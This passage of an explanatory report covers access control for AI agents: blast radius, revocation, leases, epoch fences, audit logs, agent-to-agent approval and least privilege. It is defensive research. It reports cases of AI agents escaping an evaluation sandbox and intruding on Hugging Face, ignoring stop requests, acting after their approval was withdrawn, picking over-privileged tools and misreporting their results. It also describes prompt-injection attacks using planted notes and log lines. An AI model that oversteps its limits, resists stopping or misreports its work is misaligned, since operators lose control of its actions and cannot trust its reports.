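3. Add the operations that those credentials permit on any host the network lets the attacker contact.
4. If the new operations expose more credentials, return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

Root access usually continues the chain, because it exposes every key on the new host. Permission to restart one service usually ends it.

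The 40 servers could be set up in three ways. In the first, every server holds a copy of a shared root key. The second keeps that key but adds network rules that divide the servers into four groups of ten and block connections between groups. In the third, each server accepts a different key for `patcher`, which can only start the helper with its two operations. Only the management machine holds these keys.

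| | Shared root key | Shared root key, four groups | One key per host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach from web-17 | Root on 40 servers | Root on 10 servers | Root on web-17 |
| Expected compromised servers per year | 13 | 3.8 | 0.4 |
| Reach from the management machine | Root on 40 servers | Root on 40 servers | Two operations on 40 servers |

The figures of 13 and 0.4 come from the earlier comparison of shared and separate keys. On the same assumptions, a group of ten has a 9.6% chance (1 − 0.99^10) of at least one break-in a year, which gives 40 × 0.096 = 3.8 servers.

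Network rules also help against attacks that don't use a key, such as exploiting a flaw in a service that only internal machines can contact. The shop's web servers have little reason to connect to one another, so the company could block all connections between them, making each server its own group.

None of this reduces the number of hosts the management machine can reach. The company could use four management machines with ten keys each, but it would then have four machines to protect.

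Shared services can undo the separation between groups. All 40 servers fetch packages from the same source, and if that source can also open connections to them, an intruder who takes it over from web-17 can reach every group. The package source should therefore accept connections from the servers but be unable to open connections to them. The servers should also verify what it sends, as the helper does when it checks a package's hash.

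*Bounded Agents* (2026) defines a similar limit for a chain of agents. An agent's maximum blast radius is the set of resources in its scope whose damage score, between 0 and 1, does not exceed its remaining damage budget. If each agent can pass on only part of its scope and budget, no agent can have a larger blast radius than the one above it in the chain. Someone has to choose the scores, and the infrastructure has to deduct from the budget before each action.

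That guarantee covers authority passed down the chain. It doesn't cover a hijacked agent that persuades an agent elsewhere to use its own permissions, as the search agent did with the door lock. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models two networks, one of shared credentials and tools, and one of agents that can put text in front of each other. If each hijacked agent leads to the hijacking of an average of 0.7 others through each network, an outbreak on either network alone would usually die out. With both networks the average is 1.4, and an outbreak that takes hold reaches about half of a large fleet, by the standard equation s = 1 − e^(−1.4s), where s is the share of agents reached. A map of keys and network rules would leave out the text network, which accounts for half of the connections in this example.

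### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating for their hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, agents reached further systems with the help of a credential shared by many research workloads and credentials that other people had left exposed online. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder collected more credentials there and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend.

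OpenAI had already removed the shared credential from new research workloads on 5 and 6 July, after agents compromised an internal service. This left another route open, because the workloads could still contact that service. The intrusion at Hugging Face began five days later.

OpenAI's later changes mostly concern the network. It is restricting outbound connections from its research clusters to a short list of approved destinations. The restriction also covers indirect routes through shared services and private links. High-risk workloads get no internet access, direct or indirect, except through a service that supplies cached pages. They run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls, and further controls are meant to stop a compromised workload from changing its own network rules. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that these workloads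 can still contact.

It is also building a tool to halt evaluations quickly. In late June, its staff traced suspicious scanning to an evaluation and decided they didn't need to stop the run.

### How long a withdrawn permission keeps working

When the company learns that someone has stolen a credential, it has to get every host to stop accepting that credential. The simplest method is expiry, which the agent's short-lived certificates already use. A host can reject an expired certificate without contacting another machine, but a thief who steals a certificate just after it is issued might have an hour to use it.

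A revocation list names credentials that the company has cancelled early. If web-17 downloads the list every five minutes, a cancelled certificate can keep working there for up to five minutes. An attacker on the network might also block the download, and web-17 must then either keep using an old list or refuse everyone.

A lease is permission that expires after a short time unless the holder renews it. The company can revoke a lease by refusing the next renewal, without contacting the host or the thief. The thief then keeps access for at most the time left on the lease.

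A host can avoid most of the delay by asking a central service before every action. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) notes that this adds a network step to each transaction, and considers five-minute tokens as an alternative. If a company wants to be able to cancel any link in a chain of delegated tokens, longer chains take longer to check.

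Agents work quickly, so Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, measures the delay in operations. In one simulation, an agent carries out 100 operations per unit of time, and the issuer then revokes its permission:

| Method | Most operations possible after revocation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Send the cancellation to every holder | Speed × network delay | 500 |
| Check on use | Speed × (network delay + checking delay) | 2,400 |
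| Lease | Speed × length of lease | 6,000 |
| Budget of 50 operations | 50 | 50 |

A budget works like a lease that expires after a set number of uses. Its limit holds however fast the agent works, which helps with agents that make thousands of calls. But the simulation mostly confirms the formulas. The lease does badly because it lasts 60 time units, and a lease of 5 units would have allowed 500 operations, the same number as sending cancellations. Parakhin works for Okta.

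The simulation also counts all operations equally, although the PocketOS agent deleted the database with a single request. The shop's patching agent restarts at most 40 servers in a night, so a budget of 50 would not restrain it. Setting the budget to four, the number of hosts the shop can spare, would restrain it.

Shorter-lived permissions also create problems. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a token can expire before its task is finished or stay valid after the task is complete. If the system keeps asking people to approve again, they get tired of it and grant broad, lasting permissions.

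### Work that continues after revocation

Revoking a credential doesn't cancel work already started with it. If the company revokes the agent's certificate at 02:12, the relay may still hold a signed restart command for web-18 that is valid until 02:15. Web-18 will accept the command because the signing service's key is still valid.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, set out how little the usual signs of a successful stop establish:

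| Sign | What it establishes | What may still happen |
|---|---|---|
| A service acknowledges a cancellation | The service accepted or attempted the request | Queued or prepared work takes effect |
| The agent's process ends | One program has stopped | Jobs it sent elsewhere continue |
| The issuer revokes a token | That token no longer works with the issuer | Tokens derived from it, and requests already accepted, still take effect |

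The proposed remedy is to number the periods of authority, called epochs, and to place a fence at every service that carries out actions, which refuses anything that depends on an old epoch. On the 40 servers, each signed command would include an epoch number. To stop everything, an engineer would raise the number from 7 to 8 on all the hosts, and web-18 would refuse the waiting restart. A hostile relay could withhold the new number from web-18, so the command would still need its own expiry at 02:15.

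If a second engineer has independently authorized a repair by the same agent, Zhu and Wang's protocol lets the repair continue, but only after explicitly switching it to her authority. When evidence is missing, the protocol reports the result as indeterminate rather than treating a timeout as a successful stop. In a small set of tests, a late action got through in both runs that only cancelled the task and in one run that retired the old epoch without a fence, but it failed in both runs that had a fence.

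Popular software for building agents has the same weakness. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested the approval, cancellation and timeout controls of six frameworks, including LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK. Five of them can pause for a person's approval before an action. In all five, a second action running in parallel could take effect while the person was still deciding, so a rejection came too late to stop it. In tests with real models, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. Models working on ordinary customer-service tasks usually made one change at a time, so the flaw may rarely appear in practice unless an injected instruction triggers it.

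Khan's fix is a separate program that must approve every action before it happens. It blocked all the violations and added about a millisecond per write, but this result depends on no action being able to bypass the program.

Asking an agent to stop is far less reliable than having the harness stop it. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026), agents that received a request to stop complied in only 28 of 120 trials, and 20 of those 28 were with one model, Gemini. A stop enforced by the harness worked in all 120. The harness carries out the tool calls, so this result follows from the design, but it confirms that the mechanism worked with six models. A harness-enforced stop would not affect an agent running outside the harness.

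### Permission at the moment of effect

Permission can also end while a command is running. Suppose the helper on web-17 checks an approval at 02:10:00 and spends 20 seconds downloading the package. An engineer withdraws the approval at 02:10:10, but the installation still starts at 02:10:20.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes checking authority at the commit point, the last moment at which the system can still withhold the effect. The check and the effect have to be one indivisible step, so that nothing can change between them. For an installation on web-17, the conditions would be:

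- The approval is still in force.
- The facts behind it still hold, such as the version web-17 is running.
- Earlier steps are complete, such as taking web-17 out of the load balancer.
- The approval names this exact package, operation and host.
- Nobody has cancelled the job or the agent's right to carry it out.

A single approval has to satisfy all five conditions. Suppose an engineer approves an installation while web-17 runs version 4.2.0, and someone then updates the host. A second engineer approves the installation for the new version but later withdraws that approval. A program that checks each condition separately can find an approval that is still in force (the first) and an approval for the current version (the second), even though neither approval meets both conditions.

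Santos-Grueiro tested five models on tasks in which someone withdrew approval or another condition changed partway through. Without a signal, the agents completed the task with an unauthorized change in 69% to 94% of runs, depending on the model. After a notice, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 36 runs and two Claude models never did, but two smaller models still did fairly often. A notice helps, but permission can also end after the agent's last check.

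In a second test, agents had to fix a bug and publish the result. The three stronger models made 12 attempts to publish to production after losing approval. A service that checked only whether the code repository had changed accepted all 12. A service that also checked the approval accepted none of them, but it accepted all 12 publications in runs where the approval was still valid. After losing production approval, the agents usually published to a test environment they had separate permission to use, as their instructions allowed.

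Checking an approval and making the change as one indivisible step is difficult when the approval is on one machine and the change happens on another. Santos-Grueiro's approval service issues a reservation, a single-use permission for one exact change, which the target uses up as it makes that change. A reservation can remain usable after a revocation for up to its lifetime plus any clock error, so its lifetime should be short. With 16 processes writing to separate targets, 300 milliseconds was long enough for more than 99.9% of writes.

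Killing the installer after it starts replacing files could leave web-17 with half of a new release. The helper should therefore check the approval again just before replacement starts. If permission ends after that, the helper should finish the installation and record that permission ended partway through. An engineer can restore the old version afterwards. In a run that patches 40 hosts, the helper checks before each installation, so if at most four hosts are out of service at once, withdrawing permission stops the run with no more than four installations under way.

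An intruder with root on web-17 can remove the check, so none of this restrains them. Santos-Grueiro's guarantee does not cover compromised services, effects that bypass the check, or facts that the policy leaves out.

### A runtime that pauses and kills processes

Metere (2026), in *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents*, combines leases with control over running programs. The system, Enclawed, is for agents that launch simulations on computing clusters, where one command can start processes on many machines. It works in stages:

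1. A launch gate reads the agent's command and compares the program, the number of processes and the running time with the site's policy. It refuses any launch command that it can't fully interpret, and no language model takes part in the decision.
2. Each process in an approved job joins the system with its own key.
3. A supervisor beside each process sends a heartbeat, a signed message with an increasing number and a report on whether the machine's security device has detected tampering. In the tests, it did this every second.
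4. Several coordinators agree to grant the process a lease in response to a fresh heartbeat. With four coordinators, three have to agree, so one compromised coordinator can't grant a lease alone.
5. The supervisor checks the lease every 100 milliseconds. It pauses the process if the lease lapses and resumes it when a new one arrives. It kills the process if the device reports tampering or the coordinators expel it.

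The supervisor uses its own clock to time the lease from when it sent the heartbeat, and subtracts a safety margin, so the lease always expires at the process before it expires at the coordinators. Any change to the membership or the rules starts a new epoch and cancels every lease, much like the fence that Zhu and Wang describe.

Metere tested the gate with 16 agents that ran a small model, Gemma 4. Four of them received planted orders, in notes they read or in their instructions, to start an oversized job and archive the user's home directory. Over five runs, the gate refused all 24 launches that followed these orders and allowed all 108 legitimate ones. The policy was easy to enforce because it allowed only one program with one process, and the 24 attempts repeated the same two orders. The result is good evidence that the gate applies its policy whatever the model does, but it gives little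 assurance that the gate would correctly parse every command someone might write.

Supervision added about 3 seconds to the start of each job and had no measurable effect on the computation. A 12.6-second job took 15.3 seconds, and an hour-long job would take less than 0.1% longer. In 12 further attacks on the infrastructure, such as replaying 623 old heartbeats, the system blocked the attack, recovered from it, or stopped the work.

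Metere works for Enclawed, which makes both the software and the security device that holds each machine's key. Without the device, an intruder on a machine can use that machine's keys. Metere ran the agent tests before attaching the device to the computer. In a separate attempt to run the agents with the device, it could sign only about 20 messages a second, and eight processes paused for about a second because it couldn't keep up. All the tests ran on a single computer, so nobody has yet measured how the system behaves on a real network of many hosts, the setting it was designed for.

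The runtime's guarantees don't cover some harms. An intruder who controls the job's account, or root, can stop the supervisor and leave the process running without a lease. Other services can then refuse to deal with the process, but nothing pauses it. The runtime also doesn't check whether an allowed program computes the right thing, so an agent could do real damage with a false result that looked normal. In the main test, only 5 of the 16 agents ran the simulation they were given and reported a result within 1% of the figure in their own log.

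### When the coordinators are out of reach

Enclawed fails closed, so if too few coordinators are available, every lease runs out and work stops. Metere killed two of four coordinators during a job with 6-second leases, and all 16 processes paused 3.2 seconds later. With 10-second leases, they paused after 7.8 to 7.9 seconds. The processes resumed within about two seconds of the coordinators' return. Longer leases let work continue through longer outages but give a thief more time to act.

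The number of coordinators matters too. If each is unavailable 1% of the time, independently of the others, the system stops this often:

| Coordinators | Needed to agree | Can be lost | Time stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2.0%, or 174 hours a year |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3.0%, or 260 hours a year |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.06%, or 5 hours a year |

Adding a third coordinator makes stoppages more common, because all three have to agree. One network fault can cut off several coordinators at once, so the last figure is optimistic.

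An attacker can deliberately cause a stoppage. In one of Metere's tests, two of the four coordinators refused to cooperate with the other two, and the system stopped. It couldn't expel the two that refused, because withholding a vote leaves no proof of wrongdoing, so it had to wait for an operator.

A simulation usually loses only time when it pauses, although some cluster software treats a paused process as failed, and the simulation then has to restart from a saved state. Pausing the shop's web service would take the shop offline, which might be worse than the attack. The shop should therefore apply leases to the agent's right to make changes and leave the web service running. If the coordinators fail, customers can still buy things, but patches are delayed. That delay is dangerous when attackers are already using the flaw being patched, so an engineer needs a way to install the patch without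 the coordinators.

### Tracing an action across hosts

After a break-in, a company has to find out which hosts the intruder reached and which credentials to replace. When Hugging Face was broken into, it used AI agents to reconstruct the intrusion from more than 17,000 logged events. The analysis took hours, but would normally have taken days.

Separate logs are of limited use if they don't share identifiers. Web-17's log might show that `patcher` restarted a service at 02:11, while the relay's log shows only a message number. *CSTS* (2026) argues for consistent identities for users, credentials and hosts across all logs, so that investigators can trace activity between machines. This also makes new connections easier to spot. If the shop's web servers never log in to one another, a single attempt by web-17 to log in to web-18 justifies an immediate alert.

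*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes a common record for each time information enters or leaves an agent. The record contains the time and session, the component that acted, the person or account responsible, the approval and how often the agent has used it, any lease, the checks and their results, and hashes of the inputs and outputs. The paper cites a study of existing agent logs in which approvals were rare and timestamps were absent.

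The restart of web-17 would need records in four places, all with the same nonce and approval number:

| Place | What to record |
|---|---|
| Harness | What the agent had read, where it came from, and the tool call it made |
| Signing service | The policy decision, the person responsible, the uses left on the approval, and the signing key |
| Relay | When the command arrived and when the relay delivered it |
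| web-17 | The epoch or lease in force, the result of each check, and the outcome |

The first row matters most after a prompt injection. Without it, the company can see that the agent requested the restart but not that text from an outsider in a log prompted the request. The logs should also include refused requests, because they may be the only trace of an attacker testing the limits.

Each of Shah and Kathrotia's records also contains a hash of the one before it. Changing or deleting an old record breaks the chain, unless the intruder can rewrite every later record. Enclawed guards against this by having the security device sign the latest hash once a second. The shop could also send each record to a separate machine as soon as web-17 writes it, and test that machine for the kind of losses that Jing found. An intruder with root could still write false records, but couldn't alter those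 already sent.

Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge that their design fails if an attacker controls the harness, and that an agent may find a way to act without being logged. An attacker can also flood the log with events. Comparing the records with each other catches some of these cases. For example, if a restart on web-17 has no matching entry at the signing service, either a record is missing or someone has bypassed the signature check.

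## Which controls for people and service accounts work for agents

Most of the methods that protect the 40 servers are older than AI agents. Companies also protect accounts with a second factor at login, regular reviews of permissions, alerts about unusual behaviour, and a colleague's approval for risky changes. Each of these controls assumes something about the account holder, and security specialists disagree about whether agents fit those assumptions closely enough or need their own access model.

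### The argument for a new model

Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, which the network company Cloudflare published in August 2026, argues that agents look like service accounts or very fast users, but that the controls for both suit them badly. He gives four reasons:

- Agents are short-lived. A service account may keep its key for years, while an agent's task may take minutes. The key outlives the work and can leak from a log or from memory.
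- They act fast. An agent with a database connection and a route to the internet can copy a table to an outsider before a control tuned to human speed reacts.
- What they read can steer them. An instruction to stay away from production influences a model, but text in a document can override it.
- They combine authority across steps. An agent may call a tool that calls another agent, which calls an API, and somewhere along the way the services can lose track of whose permission is in use.

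Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, start from the opposite premise, that "Agents are workloads". A workload is a running program, and it needs an identity and credentials whether or not it contains a language model. They propose no new protocols and complain that many projects reinvent existing ones. They recommend giving each agent one identifier and short-lived credentials, using OAuth for delegated rights, and never letting the model see any credential. A newer draft has replaced theirs, according to its IETF page. Both sides have commercial interests, since Cloudflare offers the kind of network controls that Silverlock recommends, and several of Kasselman's co-authors work for identity companies.

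The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cybersecurity agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, advises organisations to manage agents within their existing security frameworks, but warns that governance designed for people doesn't always work for agents.

### Testing the four premises

Many agents are short-lived, which is mainly a reason to avoid long-lived keys. An agent that exists for ten minutes can get a ten-minute certificate through SPIFFE, while the shop's patching agent does the same job every week for years. Microsoft recommends keeping an agent's identity stable, so that it has a named owner and someone can shut it down, and limiting how long its permissions last.

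Speed doesn't distinguish agents from other programs either. A faulty backup script can destroy a database in seconds, so companies shouldn't rely on a person to notice and stop it. Controls that depend on someone reacting in time are unsuitable for both agents and other programs.

Agents and scripts do differ on the third premise. A conventional patching script takes the same steps whatever the logs contain, unless it has a bug. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an update agent with broad write access to a company's devices. An insider who is not in the privileged IT group asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. A script could not have received the second request. Workload identity proves which program is running, which is nearly enough to predict what a script will do but is less informative for an agent.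 Kasselman and colleagues require credentials to be kept away from the model, but a hijacked agent can still misuse them, as it can with a credential proxy.

The fourth premise holds in part. Service accounts also call one another, and existing standards handle a single step of delegation fairly well. Agents add the problem that permissions which look harmless separately can be dangerous together. Microsoft describes an agent with access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. A conventional program with the same access moves data only along routes its developers wrote, whereas the agent chooses its own. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* therefore recommends tracking who passed authority to whom and where the information came from at every tool call. It describes limiting the combined effect of many permitted calls as a major unsolved problem.

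Sharing an agent among several people is harder still. In Silverlock's example, Alice and Bob share an agent, but only Alice is allowed to see revenue figures. The agent summarises a discussion using a source that only Alice can read, and then Bob asks it a question. If the agent answers from that source, it leaks the figures. If it uses only what both are allowed to see, it is less useful to Alice. Silverlock knows of no widely deployed system that solves this problem end to end, and his own model allows only one source of authority per task.

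Service-account controls, when strictly applied, handle agents' short lives and speed, but steering and combination require further checks on each action and on the information behind it. The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Silverlock builds on two existing standards, token exchange and DPoP, and Kasselman and colleagues expect to extend existing standards where they find gaps.

### Logins, reviews and baselines

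| Control | What it assumes | Whether this holds for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor login | The account holder has something a thief lacks, and stays in control after logging in | Only for the people who start or approve its tasks |
| Periodic access review | The work changes slowly | Yes, if the agent has a fixed job |
| Behavioural baseline | Normal behaviour is regular, and harmful behaviour looks different | For narrow routine jobs, and only in part |
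| Separation of duties | Two parties judge independently, and neither controls the other | No, if agents can approve one another |
| Human approval | The person reads the request, and the system runs exactly that request | For a few requests, but not for hundreds |

Multi-factor login usually combines a password with a phone or a security key. If a company stores an agent's password and its code generator on the same machine, an intruder who breaks in gets both. A key in protected hardware is better because an intruder can't copy it, but it doesn't help if a prompt injection hijacks an agent that has already logged in properly. The second factor is more useful for an engineer who approves releases. If she has to touch a security key to approve one, a hijacked agent can't do it for her.

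Periodic reviews have worked poorly even for conventional programs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites an analysis of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, 99.8% of which had more permissions than they needed. An agent's job also tends to grow. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad read-only role, later wants it to fix the problems it finds, and grants more access than it intended without redesigning the role. Microsoft recommends regular reviews and a new approval whenever the workflow changes materially.

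Logs can supply evidence for these reviews. The patching agent runs weekly, or 13 times a quarter, which is enough to reveal many permissions it never uses. But it might not need to restore an old release in that time, and without that permission it couldn't roll back a failed patch. Refused requests are also ambiguous evidence of what an agent needs, since Silverlock points out that an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine. He therefore leaves each change to a policy owner and applies it only to future tasks.

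Monitoring software detects unusual activity by comparing it with a behavioural baseline, a record of what an account normally does. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports on guidance from specialists at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, and AWS, Amazon's cloud division. They warn that models of human behaviour do not work for agents. Older software flags an AI coding tool that starts many processes at once as suspicious, even when the tool is working as designed. The specialists advise starting with the riskiest agents and collecting at least 30 days of data before tuning the alerts, so those agents run for a month without a proper baseline. A new model version could change an agent's behaviour and make some of that data obsolete.

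A baseline of normal behavior works well for the patching agent, which contacts the same 40 hosts every week, so an attempt to reach another host would stand out. It works less well for an agent that investigates slow checkout pages, because that agent reads different files each time. Neither agent's baseline would catch a planted instruction to restart web-02 during the usual patching hours.

### When agents approve one another

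Separation of duties divides a sensitive operation between two parties so that neither can complete it alone. In an accounts department, one employee enters an invoice and another approves the payment, so fraud requires both employees.

A company might do the same with agents by having a reviewer agent approve whatever the patching agent proposes. Jing quotes an industry analysis according to which agents, unlike people, can approve their own requests "by routing through each other". If the patching agent can create the reviewer, choose its instructions or use its credentials, the patching agent can effectively approve its own proposals.

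A reviewer may make the same mistakes as the agent even if the agent doesn't control it. Suppose, for illustration, that a sentence planted in a log fools the agent 10% of the time and fools a reviewing agent equally often. If their errors are independent, the sentence fools both in 1% of attempts (0.1 × 0.1). If they run the same model and read the same log, they may fail together, and the figure could be close to 10%. Giving the reviewer the proposed command and the company's rules, but not the log, could make shared errors less likely.

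*L3M* (2026) describes a system for running agents that relies more on permissions than on judgment. An agent can grant permissions to agents it creates but never to itself. In one arrangement, the agent that builds a program can't run it, and the agent that runs it can't change it. A hijacked builder could still produce a malicious program, but that program would run without a network connection and could write only to a new output folder.

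### Measuring separation with AuthorityLens

Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, offer a way to measure how much separation a system really has. They list outcomes that matter, such as deleting a file or reading a credential, and find the smallest groups of principals that can bring each one about. A principal counts as part of such a group only if the outcome would fail without it. Three measures follow:

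- System authority, v, is the share of the listed outcomes that the system can produce at all.
- Authority separation, m̄, is the average number of principals needed for each outcome it can produce.
- Principal authority, a, is how much one principal can do. It earns 1 for an outcome it can produce alone, 1/2 for one that needs a partner, 1/3 for one that needs two, and so on, averaged over the whole list.

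For example, on web-17 the patching agent can restart the service alone, it can install a release only with an engineer's approval, and nobody can wipe the disk. Two of these three outcomes are possible, so v = 2/3. The first requires one party and the second requires two, so m̄ = (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5. The agent's own authority is (1 + 1/2 + 0)/3 = 0.5.

Chen and colleagues applied this to 599 outcomes and 13 configurations of the coding agents Codex, OpenCode and Gemini CLI. These are some of the results:

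| Configuration | Outcomes possible, out of 599 | Average principals needed |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, a person approves | 597 | 1.467 |
| Codex, a model approves | 597 | 1.467 |
| Codex, full access | 599 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, build or plan mode | 537 | 1.000 |
| Gemini CLI, default | 552 | 1.857 |
| Gemini CLI, default with model review | 552 | 2.837 |
| Gemini CLI, "Yolo" mode | 552 | 1.013 |
| Gemini CLI, "Yolo" mode with model review | 552 | 1.993 |

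Full access hardly changes which outcomes Codex can produce, but it raises the share that the main agent can produce alone from 53% to 100%. OpenCode's plan mode blocks the agent's ordinary file editor but leaves it a command shell, so the agent can still produce the same 537 outcomes as in build mode. Gemini CLI's plan mode removes the shell, which leaves only 76 outcomes. A restriction therefore has little effect while another route to the same outcome stays open. On the 40 servers, a forgotten SSH key with broad sudo rights would reduce the separation to one, however many approvals the signing service required.

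Adding an agent increases separation only when that agent's participation becomes necessary. In Codex, agents that the main agent creates can have the same permissions as it does, so each scores the same 0.764 when a person approves requests. Chen and colleagues call this replication, because each new agent can act alone wherever the original could.

The measure does not account for how good a reviewer is, so Codex scores 1.467 whether a person or a model approves. Gemini CLI's Yolo mode with model review scores higher than its default mode, although Yolo needs a person's confirmation for only seven outcomes and the default mode for 473. If one planted sentence could persuade both the agent and its reviewer, the practical separation in Yolo mode would be closer to one than to two. In Codex's automatic mode, the reviewer can produce 134 of the outcomes by itself. The scores apply to particular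 versions and count every outcome equally. If the researchers missed a route, an outcome may need fewer principals than they found, or an outcome they counted as impossible may be possible, so the averages could be too high or too low.

### How often to ask a person

Two US officials disagreed about human approval at a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026 (MeriTalk, 2026). Ajay Phogat, who advises the chief information officer of Customs and Border Protection, said a person always has to be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, questioned whether agencies could sustain this at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He would let tools do the work and report back, with restricted privileges and continuous monitoring.

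Official guidance differs on how much human approval agents need. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended that individuals have someone review, approve and monitor what their agents do. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* reports that earlier guidance from cybersecurity agencies reserves human approval for high-impact actions.

A person who is constantly involved can notice a request that breaks no rule but makes no sense, such as a restart on the busiest shopping day, while fixed rules catch only what their writers foresaw. But constant involvement can also cause approval fatigue, in which people who face a stream of mostly harmless requests start accepting them without reading. Silverlock compares this with User Account Control in Windows, which asked for confirmation so often that users stopped paying attention to the prompt.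 Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor whose users approved 93% of their coding agent's requests. Those users weren't necessarily careless, since most of the requests may have deserved approval. To measure fatigue, researchers would have to mix harmful requests with ordinary ones and count how many of the harmful ones people accept.

If the shop required separate approval for each installation and restart, a weekly patching run would produce 80 prompts, or about 4,000 a year. An engineer can instead approve the release once for all 40 hosts and let the signing service enforce the limit of four hosts out of service. She then has one request to review each week and time to read it. High-impact requests outside that routine should still go to a person, however confident the model is.

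An approval gives little protection if the request can change afterwards. For example, someone could approve a restart of web-17 and the agent could then substitute web-18. Silverlock addresses this by freezing the complete request, including its recipient and arguments, before the check and then executing that same frozen request. The patch helper does this for files by tying each approval to a hash. The text the approver reads should also come from the signing service, not the agent.

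### From host permissions to tool permissions

An operating system grants permissions on files and programs. An agent works through tools, and a company can limit these at five levels:

| Level | Closest equivalent on a host | Rule for the patching agent |
|---|---|---|
| Which tools it can see | Which programs an account may run | Version check, status check, install and restart |
| When it may call them | Date limits on a sudo rule | Restart a host only after the load balancer has stopped sending it traffic |
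| With which arguments | Sudo's rules on arguments | One of 40 host names, and a release that the staff have approved |
| What data returns | Permission to read a file | "Running" or "failed", without the log's text |
| What it may delegate | SSH forwarding, which `restrict` turns off | Status checks to another agent, restarts to nobody |

Hiding a tool from the model makes a call to it less likely, but the harness must also refuse calls to tools that aren't on the allowed list. The SANS and AWS specialists consider refusing each tool call by default the most important pattern in agent security. It works from the first day, before there is enough data for a behavioural baseline.

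The second level can be more precise than its host equivalent. A sudo rule can specify a date, whereas the harness can take into account which steps the agent has finished. At the third level, Microsoft recommends separate roles or tools for reading and writing, since checking arguments cannot make a single all-purpose database tool safe.

Limits on reading mainly protect secrets on an ordinary host, but for an agent they also restrict what data can influence its actions. The specialists quoted by Help Net Security advise filtering results by the user's permissions before they reach the model, because a model can be prompted to reveal a record it has already read.

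Controls on delegation have the weakest equivalent on a host. Narrowed tokens can limit the authority an agent passes on, but they can't stop it from passing on information it has read, such as a password.

The harness can enforce all five levels. In case an intruder bypasses it, the helper on each host checks the arguments again, and network rules should block connections that don't go through a tool.

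### Permissions that only shrink

The Agent Access Model combines several of these levels. Silverlock proposes checking every action against the agent's identity, its task and what the task has already touched. A person first writes a template for each kind of task. When a task starts, the system limits it to the permissions that the template, the agent and the person or system starting the task all have. The agent can ask for fewer permissions, but getting more requires a new task.

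During the task, permissions can only shrink. The policy lists events, such as reading protected data, that remove certain permissions until the task ends. Silverlock calls this the Trust Ratchet, after a mechanism that turns in only one direction. His example is an agent that compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers every night:

1. At the start, the agent may fetch the report, read the ledgers, open a support case with the processor and post a summary to the finance team.
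2. The report arrives, but the harness holds it back from the model.
3. The harness and the network controls close the routes to the processor and its support desk. Each confirms that it has done so.
4. Only then does the model receive the report.
5. A planted note in a ledger leads the agent to try to attach the account history to a support case. The harness refuses, and the network would refuse a direct connection too.
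6. The agent posts its summary in a fixed format that allows a status and totals but no free text.

The order of steps 3 and 4 matters because if the model received the report first, it would briefly have both the data and a way to send it out.

The shop could use the same idea for an agent that investigates faults. After the agent reads a configuration file that contains a database password, it could no longer post free-text messages and would have to report its diagnosis by choosing from a list of known faults. This would be safer but less helpful.

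Silverlock presents a design and a worked example but reports no trial, so nobody has measured how often the design would block legitimate work. He expects a broad policy to block some. The design fails closed, so a failure in the shared record of permissions stops the affected task. It can't prevent a leak through an approved destination that an attacker controls. It is mainly meant to stop data from leaving, so a planted instruction to restart web-17 would succeed if the task still had that permission.

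### When agents choose more power than they need

An agent working within a privilege ceiling may still have a choice between a narrow tool and a powerful one. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested how eleven models make that choice in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario had three ordinary tools and three with more privilege, and any of the six could complete the task. In one scenario, the agent had to change an employee's manager and could either use the normal personnel system or write directly to the database. The ordinary tools could fail temporarily for reasons unrelated to permissions, and the agent had five turns.

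Six of the eleven models used a high-privilege tool in more than 30% of scenarios while an ordinary one was still untried. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, but below 10% for GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5. Many models had some of their worst results on infrastructure tasks, which are the closest to the shop's. DeepSeek-v3.2 chose a tool with too much privilege in 46.4% of these tasks, GPT-5.2 in 14.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 7.1%.

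Tool failures made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 scenarios, in 13 more after trying one ordinary tool, and in 35 more after trying two. The simulation may exaggerate how often this happens, since real tools don't fail so regularly. Still, an excess permission on a script's service account usually goes unused until somebody breaks in, whereas an agent may use it after an ordinary timeout. The agent at PocketOS went looking for a token after a credential mismatch.

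Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably help. It reduced the rate for one small model from 68.8% to 62.5% but raised it for another from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training specifically for least privilege worked better, lowering Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%.

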